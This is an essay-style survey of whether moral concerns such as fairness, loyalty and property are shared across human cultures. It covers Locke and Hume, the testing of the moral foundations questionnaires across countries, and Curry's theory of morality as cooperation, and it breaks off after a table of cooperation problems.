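# Shared moral concerns across human cultures, and whether other social agents would develop them

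## What would count as a shared moral concern

A moral concern is a kind of consideration, such as loyalty or fairness, that people treat as bearing on right and wrong. Some of these concerns appear in societies that have little else in common. Foragers, herders, farmers and office workers praise people who help their relatives, stand by their group, return favours and divide goods fairly, and they condemn thieves. Yet societies differ over whom one may kill, marry or own. Philosophers have argued about these similarities and differences for centuries, and anthropologists and psychologists have more recently tried to measure them. Much of the disagreement depends on what writers mean by "shared" or "universal".

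### An old disagreement

The English philosopher John Locke, in *An essay concerning human understanding* (1690), claimed that almost every moral principle meets with contempt and condemnation from some whole society or other. He took his cases from ancient history and travel books. The Greeks and Romans left unwanted infants outdoors to die, and nobody blamed them for it. The Mingrelians, a Christian people of the Caucasus, buried children alive without scruple. (Some of his material, the cannibal stories especially, is travellers' hearsay.)

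Sixty years later, David Hume considered a similar case in *A Dialogue* (1751) and reached the opposite conclusion. A character called Palamedes describes a country, Fourli, whose most admired citizen has married his sister, killed his own child and helped to murder a friend who once saved his life. Fourli is ancient Athens under a false name, with the killing of Julius Caesar added. Palamedes concludes that fashion, custom and law are the main foundation of moral judgement. Hume's narrator disagrees, and compares moral differences to the courses of the Rhine and the Rhone, which rise in the same mountain and are subject to the same gravity but flow in opposite directions because the ground slopes differently. He argues that an Athenian father who left his infant to die would say that he loved it and that the poverty it would inherit was worse than death. The narrator thinks people in every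 nation and age have admired friendship, fidelity and courage.

Locke and Hume both use infanticide as an example, and they agree about what the Greeks did. They reach different conclusions because Locke looked for a rule that parents should preserve their children, which he found some societies lacked, while Hume looked for the affection behind that rule, which he found even among people who practised infanticide.

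After searching the ethnographic record of 60 societies, Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019) concluded in *Is It Good to Cooperate?* that "Hume was right, and Locke was wrong." This is too hard on Locke, because their quotation from him uses an ellipsis in place of his exception for rules "absolutely necessary to hold society together", which he says separate societies commonly neglect in dealing with each other. Earlier in the same chapter, Locke remarks that robbers who plunder everyone else keep faith among themselves, because otherwise their gang would fall apart. He also found it unsurprising that people everywhere recommend rules from which they profit. He was arguing against the doctrine that God or nature has printed moral principles on every mind, so one could accept his whole argument and still expect every society that holds together to disapprove of theft among its own members.

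The dispute recurred in political form in 1947, when the American anthropologist Melville Herskovits wrote a "Statement on Human Rights" opposing the declaration of human rights that the United Nations was preparing. He argued that such rights encoded Euro-American notions of the individual and of private property, and would end up serving imperialist aims. Curry and colleagues attribute the text to the Executive Board of the American Anthropological Association, but according to the association's *2020 Statement on Anthropology and Human Rights* (2020), Herskovits wrote it in a personal capacity and it only later came to stand for something like an official position. The 1947 text is less relativist than its reputation suggests, since it includes the concession that all societies have ideas of right and wrong, "though they differ in their expression".

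In *Human Universals* (1991), the anthropologist Donald Brown claimed that every society has moral notions of reciprocity, generosity, empathy, etiquette, hospitality, sexual modesty and property. Curry and colleagues, who are sympathetic to much of this, point out that Brown supplied no data, so his claims remain hypotheses. The philosopher Jesse Prinz concluded in 2007 that nobody had yet identified a substantive universal moral rule.

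In *Is Morality Innate?*, Prinz considers popular candidates for innate moral universals, including rules against harm, rules of sharing and the incest taboo. He argues that each is either not universal, not innate or not essentially moral. But he accepts that people everywhere face many of the same challenges with the same mental equipment, so they often reach the same solutions, which is why most cultures have fire, clothing and marriage. He adds that rules against some kinds of harm are a precondition of social stability, which is very close to the exception Locke made. So even strong critics of moral universals accept a good deal of overlap between cultures, though they deny that it is innate.

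### Four claims under one word

Respect for property is a useful case because scholars in this debate disagree about it. Brown put it on his list. Herskovits complained in 1947 about Euro-American notions of private property, yet Curry and colleagues cite a 1952 work of his for the claim that private property "in some form or other" is a cross-cultural universal. Herskovits need not have contradicted himself, since a concern for property could be universal even if the Euro-American form of it is not.

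Someone who calls respect for property universal could be making any of four claims:

- Every society has this concern.
- Most societies have it.
- Every society that faces a certain condition has it, and others may lack it. (This makes it a conditional universal.)
- Every society has it and ranks it equally high among its concerns.

Evidence can settle one of these without settling the others. Curry and colleagues report that 70 of the 84 cultures with relevant data in an older cross-cultural database recognised private property. This is good support for the claim that most cultures recognise it. Taken at face value, the other 14 count against the claim that every culture does, though coders may have marked it absent because the ethnography was thin, not because the culture lacked it. Recognising property is also not quite the same as thinking it morally good to respect it, so even the 70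 are indirect evidence about morals.

If a band of foragers carried almost nothing, ate what they gathered the same day, never quarrelled over ownership, and had no moral view of theft, the claim about every society would be false. The conditional claim would still hold, because these foragers don't compete over things that one person can hold and another can take. Refuting it would require a society where people often compete over such things but don't disapprove when members rob one another. The conditional claim is therefore harder to refute, and so easier to abuse. Its defender has to be able to tell whether this competition exists in a given place without first checking whether people there disapprove of theft, or the claim becomes true by definition.

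In a comment published alongside the work of Curry and colleagues, the psychologist Paul Bloom asked whether finding a society that did not see respect for prior possession as morally good would be a problem for their theory, and whether it would matter if all its members were two years old. Curry and colleagues predict moral approval of cooperative behaviour to the extent that the underlying problem of cooperation arises, so Bloom's society is not a counterexample unless someone shows that its members face the problem. Bloom also mentions communities of anarchists who reject deference to superiors, which raises the question of whose opinion counts as a society's. A workable answer is that a society has a concern when its members generally praise and blame one another by it, even if some object.

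Hardly anyone argues that all cultures rank moral concerns the same way. Hume expected people to admire military virtues more in times of war and disorder, and Curry and colleagues had the impression from their ethnographies that some societies put family before group and others did the reverse. Two villages might both condemn theft but differ over what outweighs it, so that in one of them a man would be ashamed to complain when a hungry cousin emptied his store.

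### Concerns, rules and exceptions

A concern is also broader than a rule. The societies that Curry and colleagues examined varied considerably in who could own property and what they could own. Owners might be men, women, children or chiefs, and property might be land, movable goods or other people. The researchers acknowledge that if they had coded these narrower categories separately, each would have turned up less often. How universal property appears therefore depends partly on how narrowly the categories are defined.

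Prinz uses the term "rule schema" for a level between a broad concern and a specific rule. His example is "Don't harm x, unless P", where each culture fills in who x is and what the exceptions P are. A schema for property could be "Don't take what belongs to x, unless P". In one culture x might be any adult and P a famine, while in another x might be a chief and P might hardly ever apply.

Prinz thinks that schemas are easy to construct. If a culture may put anything in the place of P, then "avoid harm unless there is an overriding reason" amounts to "avoid harm except where it's okay not to", and one could swap in any verb and still have a true rule. He quotes the anthropologist Clifford Geertz, who makes a similar point that people everywhere do have some sense of "mine and thine", but that knowing this doesn't help much in describing humankind.

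Prinz's objection is good, and it sets a standard for the evidence. A claim that respect for property is shared is informative only if it rules something out. It might imply that people think taking another's goods needs an excuse while using their own does not, or that the accepted excuses follow a pattern across societies, such as need, rank or the victim's being an outsider. If the excuses varied at random, Prinz would be right that the universal is empty.

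Hume runs into the same difficulty. He traces all praise to qualities that are useful or agreeable, to oneself or to others, and these categories are so general that almost any custom fits them. To his credit, he acknowledges a limit to his account. Palamedes confronts the narrator with Diogenes, the philosopher who indulged his appetites in public, and Pascal, the religious thinker who denied himself innocent pleasures in private. Each was widely admired in his own age. The narrator replies that people who lead such "artificial lives" no longer live as others do, and that no one can say what will please them. Hume's universal principles therefore hold among people who live by the maxims of ordinary social life, so his claim is also conditional.

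### What people hold right and what is right

All of this concerns the descriptive question of what people treat as right and wrong. Counting societies cannot answer the normative question of what really is right or wrong. For example, some peoples in the ethnographic record owned slaves, and presumably thought it wrong to steal a neighbour's slave. That is evidence of a moral concern with property, but it does not justify slavery.

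Locke separated the question of whether people agree on moral principles from the question of whether those principles are true. He wrote that the variety of moral opinion no more casts doubt on the truth of moral principles than ignorance of geometry casts doubt on the angles of a triangle. Anthropologists have found it harder to keep the two questions apart. In 1999 the American Anthropological Association reversed its 1947 stance and adopted a declaration that takes the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as its baseline and accepts a duty to oppose violations. In a 2020 statement, the association attributed the change to the spread of human rights in international politics after the Cold War and to anthropologists' activism on behalf of vulnerable indigenous peoples. These developments concerned what anthropologists thought they should do, and nobody had shown that moral codes had become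 more alike in the meantime.

### Three features of social life

If Locke's exception is roughly right, the next question is what a society needs to hold together. Three features of social life look like plausible sources of moral concerns.

One is the need to coordinate. In a coordination problem, each party does best by matching its action to the others', and more than one match would work. Drivers, for example, can all keep left or all keep right. Ownership is partly a coordination problem. "Whoever finds it keeps it" and "whoever owns the land keeps it" can both prevent a fight over a fallen tree full of honey, as long as everyone follows the same rule.

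Another is sociality, which means living over time among others who can help, harm, remember and respond. A thief passing through a town risks less than one who must go on living beside his victims and may need their help.

Shared resources are things that several parties want or use, where one party's use leaves less for the rest. They often create a social dilemma, in which each party gains by not cooperating although all do better if all cooperate. For example, every herder on a common pasture gains by adding another animal, but if they all do, the grass runs out. Where nothing is scarce, there is little need for rules about taking.

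This grouping is a convenient way to arrange the evidence, not an established taxonomy. Curry and colleagues distinguish seven types of cooperation, and most real quarrels over property involve all three features. The grouping also fits concern for kin badly. Biologists explain much of the help that animals give to relatives by shared genes. A gene that leads an animal to help its kin can spread because the kin are likely to carry copies of it. This mechanism doesn't require a convention, memory of past favours or a common pasture.

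### Two obstacles to counting societies

Much of the evidence comes from Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic (WEIRD) populations, which have supplied most participants in psychology studies. Curry and colleagues found that earlier questionnaire research on moral values typically sampled university students, people in WEIRD societies or people with internet access. Adding countries doesn't necessarily fix this, because students in 30 countries have all been through school and sat exams, and may resemble one another more than they resemble a herder in their own country. If they all disapprove of theft, it could be because respect for property is a human constant, or because they all grew up with police, shops and written law. Curry and colleagues also complain that many questionnaires don't measure moral judgement, since they ask whether a person or a society has some trait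 and not whether the trait is good.

Ethnographies reach much further, but they raise Galton's problem, named after the Victorian scientist Francis Galton. Neighbouring societies are not independent cases. They may descend from one parent society, have borrowed from each other, or have taken the same law from the same conqueror. If ten island peoples have the same rule about fruit trees, each may have come up with it separately, or one may have come up with it and the others inherited or copied it. This matters most for conditional claims. If fruit trees and the rule spread together from a single source, they will occur together on all ten islands even if the trees did nothing to produce the rule. Researchers try to reduce the problem by drawing societies from widely separated regions. Curry and colleagues used a sample designed for this purpose, and acknowledge that it doesn't remove the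 problem completely. Researchers can now also apply statistical corrections during analysis, which could allow larger samples.

Two theories dominate attempts to explain the overlap. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt and his colleagues propose in moral foundations theory that people have a small set of evolved predispositions to react to particular moral concerns, and that each culture develops these in its own way. Curry and colleagues propose in their theory of morality-as-cooperation that moral rules are solutions to recurrent problems of cooperation. The theories differ on respect for property, which is one of the seven kinds of morality that Curry and colleagues derive from cooperation but is not listed separately among the standard five moral foundations.

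## Moral foundations theory and its questionnaire tests

Moral foundations theory, which psychologists have used in hundreds of studies over the past two decades, proposes that individual minds have evolved predispositions called moral foundations. The foundations that people have in common should explain why moral concerns overlap between societies. Most of the evidence comes from questionnaires, and psychologists still disagree about whether a questionnaire that Americans wrote for English speakers measures the same things in Tehran or Lima.

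### Where the theory came from

In 1987 the anthropologist Richard Shweder and his colleagues reported that Brahmins in India thought it immoral for a son to eat meat or cut his hair in the ten days after his father's death. Either act would break the purity practices that surround "death pollution". Most Americans would hardly see this as a moral matter, since neither act hurts or cheats anyone. Moral psychologists of the time mostly studied harm and justice, and their theories did not easily account for such a case.

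Ten years later, Shweder and colleagues proposed three "ethics". The ethic of autonomy covers harm to individuals and violations of their rights. The ethic of community covers the duties that come with a person's place in a family or group. The ethic of divinity covers sanctity and pollution, and is the one the Brahmin son violates.

In 1992 the anthropologist Alan Fiske proposed a different classification, relational models theory, in which people everywhere build their relationships from four patterns. They may hold things in common (communal sharing), defer by rank (authority ranking), take turns or return like for like (equality matching), or deal in proportions, as when pay depends on hours worked (market pricing). Much moral offence comes from applying the wrong pattern. For example, a dinner guest who offers his host a fair price for the meal is rude because he applies market pricing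 where it doesn't belong.

Haidt and Craig Joseph drew on this work, and on evolutionary psychology, in a paper of 2004. They proposed five candidates for the psychological foundations on which cultures build their moralities. Atari, Haidt and colleagues, in *Morality Beyond the WEIRD* (2023), give them as care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. An invented offence illustrates each of the first four, and Shweder's case the last:

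- Care: a man kicks a dog because he is in a bad mood.
- Fairness: a shopkeeper gives strangers short weight.
- Loyalty: a player passes her team's plans to its rivals.
- Authority: a pupil mocks an elderly teacher to his face.
- Purity: a son eats meat while his father's death still pollutes the household.

Haidt and his colleagues call care and fairness the "individualizing" foundations, because they protect individuals from harm and unfair treatment. They call the other three "binding", because they hold groups together.

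Moral foundations theorists claim that children are born with some readiness to find contamination disgusting and wrong, and that a Brahmin upbringing attaches this reaction to meat, hair and a dead father. Children still have to learn specific rules, such as ten days of mourning. Wild, Fobi and Möhring, in *Inspecting the factors of individualizing and binding moral value orientation* (2025), describe the idea as a genetic first "draft" of morality that experience and culture revise. The theory also assumes that moral judgement starts with quick intuitions and that reasoning mostly comes afterwards. Its final assumption is pluralism, the view that morality consists of several separate concerns that do not reduce to a single one such as harm.

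### What counts as a foundation

Without some test for membership, a list like this could grow for ever. In 2013 the psychologist Jesse Graham and colleagues set out five criteria for a foundation:

- People often invoke the concern when they judge conduct that does not affect them personally.
- Violations produce an automatic emotional reaction.
- The concern is ubiquitous across cultures, "though not necessarily" universal.
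- There is evidence of innate preparedness, such as early signs of the reaction in infants.
- Evolutionary theorists already had a good model of how such a readiness could evolve.

The last criterion is meant to stop psychologists from inventing an evolutionary story for whatever they find. The criterion on culture is weaker than the theory's reputation suggests. It requires only that most societies have the concern, which is just one of the four claims that "universal" can cover, so one society with no concern for purity would not disqualify purity as a foundation.

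But Atari and colleagues also call the five concerns "universally available", which is a claim about everyone. The two statements are compatible if everyone is innately ready to develop all five concerns but some cultures leave some of them undeveloped. This makes the theory hard to refute by counting societies, because a defender can attribute any missing concern to culture. The theory then has to be tested with evidence of innate preparedness, which questionnaires for adults are poorly suited to provide.

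Haidt and his colleagues call the five foundations the candidates with the strongest evidence. They have never insisted that there are exactly five, and they have since changed the list.

### How the first questionnaire works

Graham and colleagues published the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, now known as MFQ-1, in 2011. It has 30 items, six for each foundation, split equally between two parts. In one part, respondents rate how relevant certain considerations are when they decide whether something is right or wrong. One fairness item is "Whether or not some people were treated differently from others". In the other part, they agree or disagree with statements such as "People should not do things that are disgusting, even if no one is harmed", which belongs to purity. Ratings run from 0 to 5, and a respondent's score for each foundation is the average of their answers to its six items.

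The scores correlate with other measures in plausible ways. In the United States, liberals score slightly higher than conservatives on care and fairness, and conservatives score higher on loyalty, authority and purity. Several teams have replicated this result. People with high purity scores tend to attend religious services more often and to feel disgust more easily.

None of this establishes that there are five separate things to measure. For that, researchers use factor analysis. They assume that a few hidden quantities, called factors, lie behind the answers, and that each answer depends on them roughly like this:

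answer = intercept + (loading × strength of the concern) + noise

The loading is how strongly answers to an item depend on the concern. The intercept is the typical answer of a person at zero on the hidden scale, so it reflects how easy the item is to agree with for reasons unrelated to the concern. If loyalty is one factor, people who agree with one loyalty item more than average should tend to agree more with the other five, and their loyalty answers should predict their purity answers less well. Researchers compare the correlations that a five-factor model implies with the correlations in the data. A common measure of fit is the comparative fit index (CFI), which is 1 for a perfect fit. Researchers usually hope for .95 and often settle for .90.

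### When two countries' scores mean different things

Comparing countries requires measurement invariance, which means that the items work the same way in each. Researchers distinguish three main levels of it, and each presupposes the one before:

- Configural invariance: the same items go with the same factors in every country.
- Metric invariance: the loadings are also the same.
- Scalar invariance: the intercepts are also the same.

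Suppose researchers measure loyalty in two imaginary countries, Arland and Borland, by asking people how much they agree with the statement "I am proud of my country's history". Loyalty averages 2 on the hidden scale in both countries. In Arland the item has an intercept of 1 and a loading of 1, so the average answer is 3. Borland started and lost a war two generations ago, and its schools teach the subject at length. Borlanders are as loyal to their friends, towns and teams as Arlanders, but they all hesitate to agree because of the word "history". The loading there is also 1, but the intercept is 0, so the average answer is 2. Researchers who compared the raw averages would wrongly conclude that Borlanders care less about loyalty.

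Within Borland, more loyal people still give higher answers to the item. The countries have metric invariance without scalar invariance, so researchers can compare how loyalty relates to age or religion in each country but cannot rank the two countries on loyalty. If the item's loading in Borland were only 0.2, large differences in loyalty would barely change the answers, and comparing those relationships would also be misleading. If Borlanders' answers about history correlated with their answers about obeying elders and not with the other loyalty items, the two questionnaires would not be measuring the same set of concerns.

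Graham and colleagues found that respondents from South, East and Southeast Asia were more concerned about loyalty and purity than Western respondents, and only very slightly more concerned about the other foundations. All the respondents answered in English on an American academic website, yourmorals.org, so they were probably unusual in their own countries. Nobody had yet tested whether the items worked in the same way for both groups, which is a practical problem for these early findings.

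### Conflicting tests of the first questionnaire

Graham and colleagues reported that a five-factor model fitted their data better than a two-factor model (individualizing and binding) or a one-factor model. Teams in New Zealand, Sweden, Turkey and elsewhere ranked the three models in the same order. Atari and colleagues concede that the five-factor model's fit was well below the usual thresholds in all these studies. Its advantage over the other two models therefore doesn't show that it fits well. People's answers to the six questions for each foundation also correlated with each other less than they should, especially outside the West.

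By 2019, two studies using a 20-item short form, with four items per foundation, had reached quite different conclusions. Doğruyol, Alper and Yılmaz (2019), in *The Five-Factor Model of the Moral Foundations Theory Is Stable*, analysed data from 30 societies and concluded that there are at least five moralities, as the theory predicts. Iurino and Saucier, whose study Atari and colleagues cite, tried the short form in 27 countries and could not establish the invariance that comparisons between countries require. In the first nine countries they examined, the standard model never gave a usable result because the software kept estimating a correlation above 1 between two supposedly separate factors. Such a correlation is impossible and usually means that the model has more factors than can be distinguished in the answers.

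The two results can be reconciled, because a five-factor pattern could be visible in the pooled answers of many countries but too faint to recover in most of them separately. Doğruyol's team divided societies into WEIRD and non-WEIRD blocs, which Atari and colleagues consider too crude. When researchers pool many countries, local oddities partly cancel and the large samples make the estimates more stable. Iurino and Saucier fitted their models country by country, with a few hundred students in each and only four items per foundation, so the same oddities could easily make the model fail.

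The teams were also answering different questions. Doğruyol and colleagues found the same five factors in both blocs, but the item loadings differed between the blocs. This is configural invariance without metric invariance, so even the favourable study does not justify ranking countries by their scores. The disagreement is about whether there are five factors, and the favourable result on that question comes from a much coarser comparison.

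The questionnaire did worse when Atari, Graham and Morteza Dehghani compared Iran with the United States in 2020. They found that invariance failed at all three levels. Some items were hard to translate into Persian, including "I would call some acts wrong on the grounds that they are unnatural". The researchers also drew a network for each country, linking foundations whose scores rise and fall together. The American network split into two separate groups, with care and fairness in one and loyalty, authority and purity in the other. In the Iranian network, all five foundations were densely connected.

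A British team could not reproduce the five factors in the United Kingdom either, so cultural distance does not seem to explain all of these problems. The team suggested that two factors, "compassion" and "traditionalism", might account for the British answers.

### Two kinds of fairness

By 2023 the theory's founders had accepted that they needed a new questionnaire and a revised list of foundations. Some critics had complained that the theory neglected concern about inequality. Others had argued that rewarding people in proportion to what they contribute is a separate idea from treating them alike. These two ideas are close to Fiske's market pricing and equality matching, which the original fairness foundation had combined. Atari and colleagues therefore replaced fairness with equality and proportionality, making six foundations, and wrote a new questionnaire, MFQ-2.

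The researchers began with 116 candidate statements and dropped the "relevance" format, which had confused people. They cut the pool in three rounds, first with respondents in India and the United States, then with Iran added, and finally in the United States, Ecuador and China. They had hoped for 200 Iranians but stopped at 100 because economic sanctions prevented them from paying anyone. In the main study, 3,902 people from 19 new populations, a little over 200 from each, rated how well each of the remaining 50 statements described them on a scale from 1 to 5. The populations included Argentina, Egypt, Japan, Kenya, Russia and the United Arab Emirates. The researchers kept the 36 statements that worked best, six per foundation.

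The table gives the main results from Atari and colleagues. Reliability measures how strongly the six items of a foundation correlate with one another, and .70 is a common minimum. The next column gives the percentage of item intercepts that differed notably between populations, and the researchers treated up to 25% as acceptable. The last column gives the correlation between scores and a population's cultural distance from the United States.

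| Foundation | Example item | Average reliability | Intercepts that differ | Correlation with distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | "Caring for people who have suffered is an important virtue." | .90 | 5.3% | .16 |
| Equality | "Our society would have fewer problems if people had the same income." | .89 | 21.9% | .16 |
| Proportionality | "I think people who are more hardworking should end up with more money." | .83 | 11.4% | .18 |
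| Loyalty | "It upsets me when people have no loyalty to their country." | .89 | 24.6% | .25 |
| Authority | "I think obedience to parents is an important virtue." | .86 | 16.7% | .15 |
| Purity | "I believe chastity is an important virtue." | .82 | 39.5% | .43 |

MFQ-2 is a much better instrument than MFQ-1. Its lowest reliability in any population was .73, for purity in Japan, and loadings hardly differed between populations. Five of the six foundations passed the 25% test for intercepts. Loyalty only just passed, since 28 of its 114 intercepts (six items in each of 19 populations) differed and one more would have exceeded 25%. Purity clearly failed, and the researchers advise caution in comparing its averages.

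The evidence for six factors is more mixed. When the researchers pooled all the respondents and let items relate to more than one factor, the CFI was an excellent .979. When they tested the same structure across the 19 populations in a stricter model, it was .896, just below even the lenient threshold. They call this a good fit and strong evidence of configural invariance. Calling the evidence strong is generous, though the description has some basis because their other measures of fit were acceptable.

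Some items also turned out to belong elsewhere. The statement that a sports team draws its strength from its members' loyalty had a loading of only .10 on the loyalty factor and .36 on authority. The items that do define loyalty are about one's country, with loadings from .70 to .83. For this questionnaire, then, loyalty is mostly patriotism, which is a narrower thing than standing by one's group, and an odd thing to ask of people whose group is a camp of thirty. Purity depends similarly on two statements about chastity and virginity. (Whether purity is a moral domain of its own is a further dispute.)

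Scores on equality and proportionality were only weakly correlated, averaging .21 across the 19 populations, so a person's score on one tells you very little about their score on the other. The correlation ranged from −.04 in Belgium, essentially zero, to .47 in the United Arab Emirates, where people who valued one moderately tended to value the other. Atari and colleagues suggest that the two are more independent in more WEIRD populations, but the correlation behind this suggestion was .40 with a standard error of .32, which is too uncertain to rely on.

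This matters for the claim that dividing goods fairly is a shared moral concern, because two people can both insist on a fair division but mean rules that conflict whenever one of them has done more of the work. Prinz's complaint about empty schemas applies if "fairness" just means whichever division a culture approves of. The revised theory specifies two definite rules, so its claims could turn out to be wrong.

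In all 19 populations, the average score for proportionality was higher than the average for equality. Most of the equality items are about equal incomes or resources for a whole society, and someone who would never take more than their share of a meal could easily reject them. The scores are therefore weak evidence that people everywhere prefer merit to equal shares.

### Purity and distance from the United States

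The measure of cultural distance runs from 0, for identical populations, to 1, and in this study it ranged from .053 for New Zealand to .234 for Egypt. Five of the 19 populations had no figure. Respondents in more distant populations scored higher on all six foundations, though the link for equality was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for making six comparisons. Part of this pattern might reflect a greater readiness to agree with any statement. But the correlation with distance was stronger for purity, at .43, than for any other foundation, the next highest being .25.

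That contrast fits Shweder's observation that purity matters more outside the West. But purity is the one foundation whose averages can't safely be compared, and religion may explain the apparent effect of distance. Of the populations with a distance figure, Egypt and Morocco were the furthest from the United States, and over 94% of respondents in each were Muslim. Muslims in the study averaged 3.94 on purity, Christians 3.21 and people without a religion 2.45. Japan is further from the United States than most of the others, and nearly half of its respondents had no religion. It averaged 2.63 on purity, about the same as New Zealand. If distance itself made people care about purity, Japan should have scored higher, although Japanese respondents gave low ratings to nearly everything.

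The division into individualizing and binding foundations also failed to appear in most populations. Atari and colleagues looked for clusters among the six foundations in each of the 19 populations and found only a single cluster in 16 of them. Ireland and New Zealand roughly matched the American pattern, with care and equality on one side. Peru also had two clusters, but equality was grouped with purity. The division, which made the theory famous in American politics, may be largely a feature of a few English-speaking countries.

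The study covers more than four continents, but its respondents were people a commercial survey company could reach online. Those in Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa answered in English. Even if the questionnaire shows full measurement invariance among such respondents, it could still fail among people who can't read it.

### Tests in Ghana and Tanzania

Wild and colleagues extended the testing of MFQ-2 to Ghana by reanalysing answers from 1,049 trainee teachers at a university there. They found support for the six separate foundations, but only weak support for a higher level at which these combine into individualizing and binding orientations. This matches the pattern in the 19 populations. However, the trainees were a convenience sample from one institution, and trainee teachers have spent most of their lives in school.

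Wild and colleagues also argue that the theory suits the ethics of the Akan, Ghana's largest ethnic group. They suggest that Akan respect for parents, elders and chiefs matches the authority foundation, and that strong religious belief matches purity. These parallels are reasonable but easy to draw, because six broad categories can usually cover most of what any society admires. The same passage mentions hospitality and honesty among the Akan virtues, and neither has a foundation of its own.

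*Unearthing the Foundations*, a preprint by Michal Misiak and colleagues (2026 version), describes a more demanding test in northern Tanzania. The participants were Hadza, who hunt and gather, Datoga, who herd livestock, and Iraqw, who farm and keep animals. Because many people in such communities read little or not at all, the researchers developed the Moral Foundations Boards, a set of pictures of moral violations, and used them to gauge how sensitive people were to each kind. A sample of Americans did the same task for comparison.

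The five-factor structure did not appear consistently. Hadza and Datoga participants were more sensitive than the Americans to violations of purity and less so to violations of care. The first version of *Unearthing the Foundations* presented the results as a challenge to "claims of structural universality". The later version concludes only that the findings "question the structural consistency" of the five-factor model.

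The more modest wording is right, because if five factors fail to emerge from a new set of pictures, the fault may lie with the theory or with the pictures. A drawing of someone hurting an animal might look cruel to an American but ordinary to a hunter. The same doubt applies to the comparisons of purity and care, which assume that the pictures measure the same two concerns in each population. The failure to find a common structure is a reason to question that assumption. Still, the theory did not pass one of its few tests among people who do not live in industrial societies.

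### Everyday norms in 90 societies

In *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures*, Eriksson and colleagues (2025) asked 25,422 people in 90 societies how appropriate it is to do ordinary things in ordinary places, such as kissing on a bus or arguing in a library. They were not trying to find five or six factors. The study covered 150 combinations of fifteen behaviours and ten situations. Some participants also said whether a person who disapproved would mainly see the behaviour as vulgar, inconsiderate or lacking sense. They could also answer "other" or say that no one would disapprove. The researchers link vulgarity to purity and inconsiderateness to care.

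Nine dilemmas measured broader moral priorities by setting an individualizing concern against a binding one. In a typical dilemma, people judged whether someone forced to choose should cause another person pain or be disloyal to their own kin. Societies' scores ranged from −1.9 in Ethiopia, where people leaned towards binding concerns, to 1.3 in Sweden, where they leaned towards individualizing ones.

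The researchers split the societies in half by this score and compared what people saw as the problem with each of the 150 combinations. The halves agreed closely, with correlations of .96 for vulgarity, .92 for inconsiderateness and .88 for lacking sense. People in both halves saw kissing in a job interview as vulgar and laughing out loud in a library as inconsiderate. Vulgarity depended mostly on the behaviour itself, while inconsiderateness depended heavily on where it took place, which makes sense if being inconsiderate depends on who else is affected.

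People differed more in what they would tolerate. Societies that leaned towards individualizing concerns were more permissive overall, especially about vulgar behaviour, but relatively strict about inconsiderate behaviour. The researchers estimate that the distance between Ethiopia and Sweden corresponds to a gap of about 0.9 points on a six-point scale of appropriateness, and they describe the variation between societies as relatively small. Compared with a study from twenty years earlier, people had also become more tolerant of crying and of listening to music on headphones, and less tolerant of flirting and arguing.

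This is the best questionnaire evidence for a view close to Hume's, that people in different societies recognise the same considerations but give them different weight. The evidence is limited because participants had to choose from a short list of problems that the researchers had drawn up, and more than half of the participants were students. Agreement between two halves of the world can also hide disagreement between societies within them. Participants rated how appropriate actions were, and the actions included some that few people think morally wrong, such as reading a newspaper at the cinema.

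The dilemmas also had problems with invariance. They showed the same single-factor structure across societies, but some items were biased in some places, and Eriksson and colleagues advise caution in comparing scores. In Kuwait and Saudi Arabia, the survey left out the items on breaking a religious rule and breaking with a strong tradition. The researchers had to estimate those answers from the other items, although real answers would have been especially useful in these two societies.

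### What the answers can establish

Questionnaires are good at showing which concerns rise and fall together among the people of a given place. Current evidence fairly securely separates equality from proportionality among literate people with internet access, but whether individualizing concerns separate from binding ones depends mostly on the place. Questionnaires can also measure relative endorsement, provided that the items pass tests of invariance. The MFQ-2's care items do well enough on these tests, but its purity items do so badly that ranking nations by purity would be unwise.

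The questionnaire tests provide very little evidence about innateness. If a country's schools and temples teach chastity and clean speech together, answers about the two will correlate there, whether or not evolution contributed. People in a society where the five factors blur into one could still have been born with five separate reactions, because Haidt and his colleagues expect culture to change innate reactions. So the failure among the Hadza does not refute the claim that the foundations are innate, and a success would not have confirmed it. Studies of infants and other animals bear on that claim more directly.

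People's answers are also an uncertain guide to their conduct. *The cognitive and cultural foundations of moral behavior*, by a team that included Aiyana Willard and Dimitris Xygalatas, reports a study of more than 600 people at eight field sites, including foragers, herders and people who depended entirely on markets. The researchers asked participants what makes a person good or bad, then ran an economic experiment in which they could break the rules to favour someone. Participants who mentioned honesty or dishonesty were only slightly more likely to follow the rules.

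Finally, factor analysis can only find factors that the questionnaire's items cover. None of the 36 statements in MFQ-2 concerns theft or the duty to return a favour, so no analysis of the answers could reveal a foundation for property or reciprocity. Curry and colleagues count both, along with family, among the theory's main omissions.

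## Cooperation problems and the rules that solve them

Moral foundations theorists started from moral concerns that anthropologists and psychologists had already described, then looked for evolutionary explanations. Oliver Scott Curry and his colleagues instead began by searching game theory and evolutionary biology for recurrent problems of cooperation, then predicted that people would regard the solution to each one as morally good. Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each party's result depends on what the others do. This approach can predict morals that nobody has measured yet, but it relies on simple games resembling the situations people actually face.

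### Seven problems of cooperation

Cooperation requires a non-zero-sum game, in which everyone can come out ahead, rather than a zero-sum game, in which one party can gain only what another loses. Curry and colleagues argue that natural selection has favoured strategies for achieving these joint gains throughout the history of life, and that humans inherited many of them from primates that had lived in groups for some 50 million years. People have since added inventions such as laws. According to morality-as-cooperation, these inherited instincts and later inventions together make up morality. Curry, Jones Chesters and Van Lissa (2019) write in *Mapping morality with a compass* that strategies for avoiding predators or choosing a habitat have no moral status because they don't involve cooperation between people.

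The table lists the seven problems the theory currently covers. The last column, which is not part of the theory, relates each problem to sociality, shared resources and the need to coordinate.

| Moral concern | Problem | Solution | Virtues | Vices | Feature of social life |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family | Whether to help relatives | Helping kin | Care for kin | Neglect, incest | None of the three fits well |
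| Group loyalty | Coordination | Acting together | Loyalty, unity, conformity | Betrayal, treason | Need to coordinate, also sociality |
| Reciprocity | Social dilemma | Helping those who help | Trustworthiness, forgiveness | Cheating, ingratitude | Sociality, also shared resources |
| Bravery | Contest over a resource | Displays of strength | Bravery, fortitude, generosity | Cowardice, miserliness | Shared resources, also sociality |
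| Deference | Contest over a resource | Displays of submission | Respect, obedience, humility | Disrespect, hubris | Shared resources, also sociality |
| Fairness | Dispute over something divisible | Dividing it | Fairness, impartiality | Favouritism | Shared resources, also need to coordinate |
| Property | Dispute over something one party holds | Leaving it with the holder | Respect for property | Theft, trespass | Shared resources, also need to coordinate |

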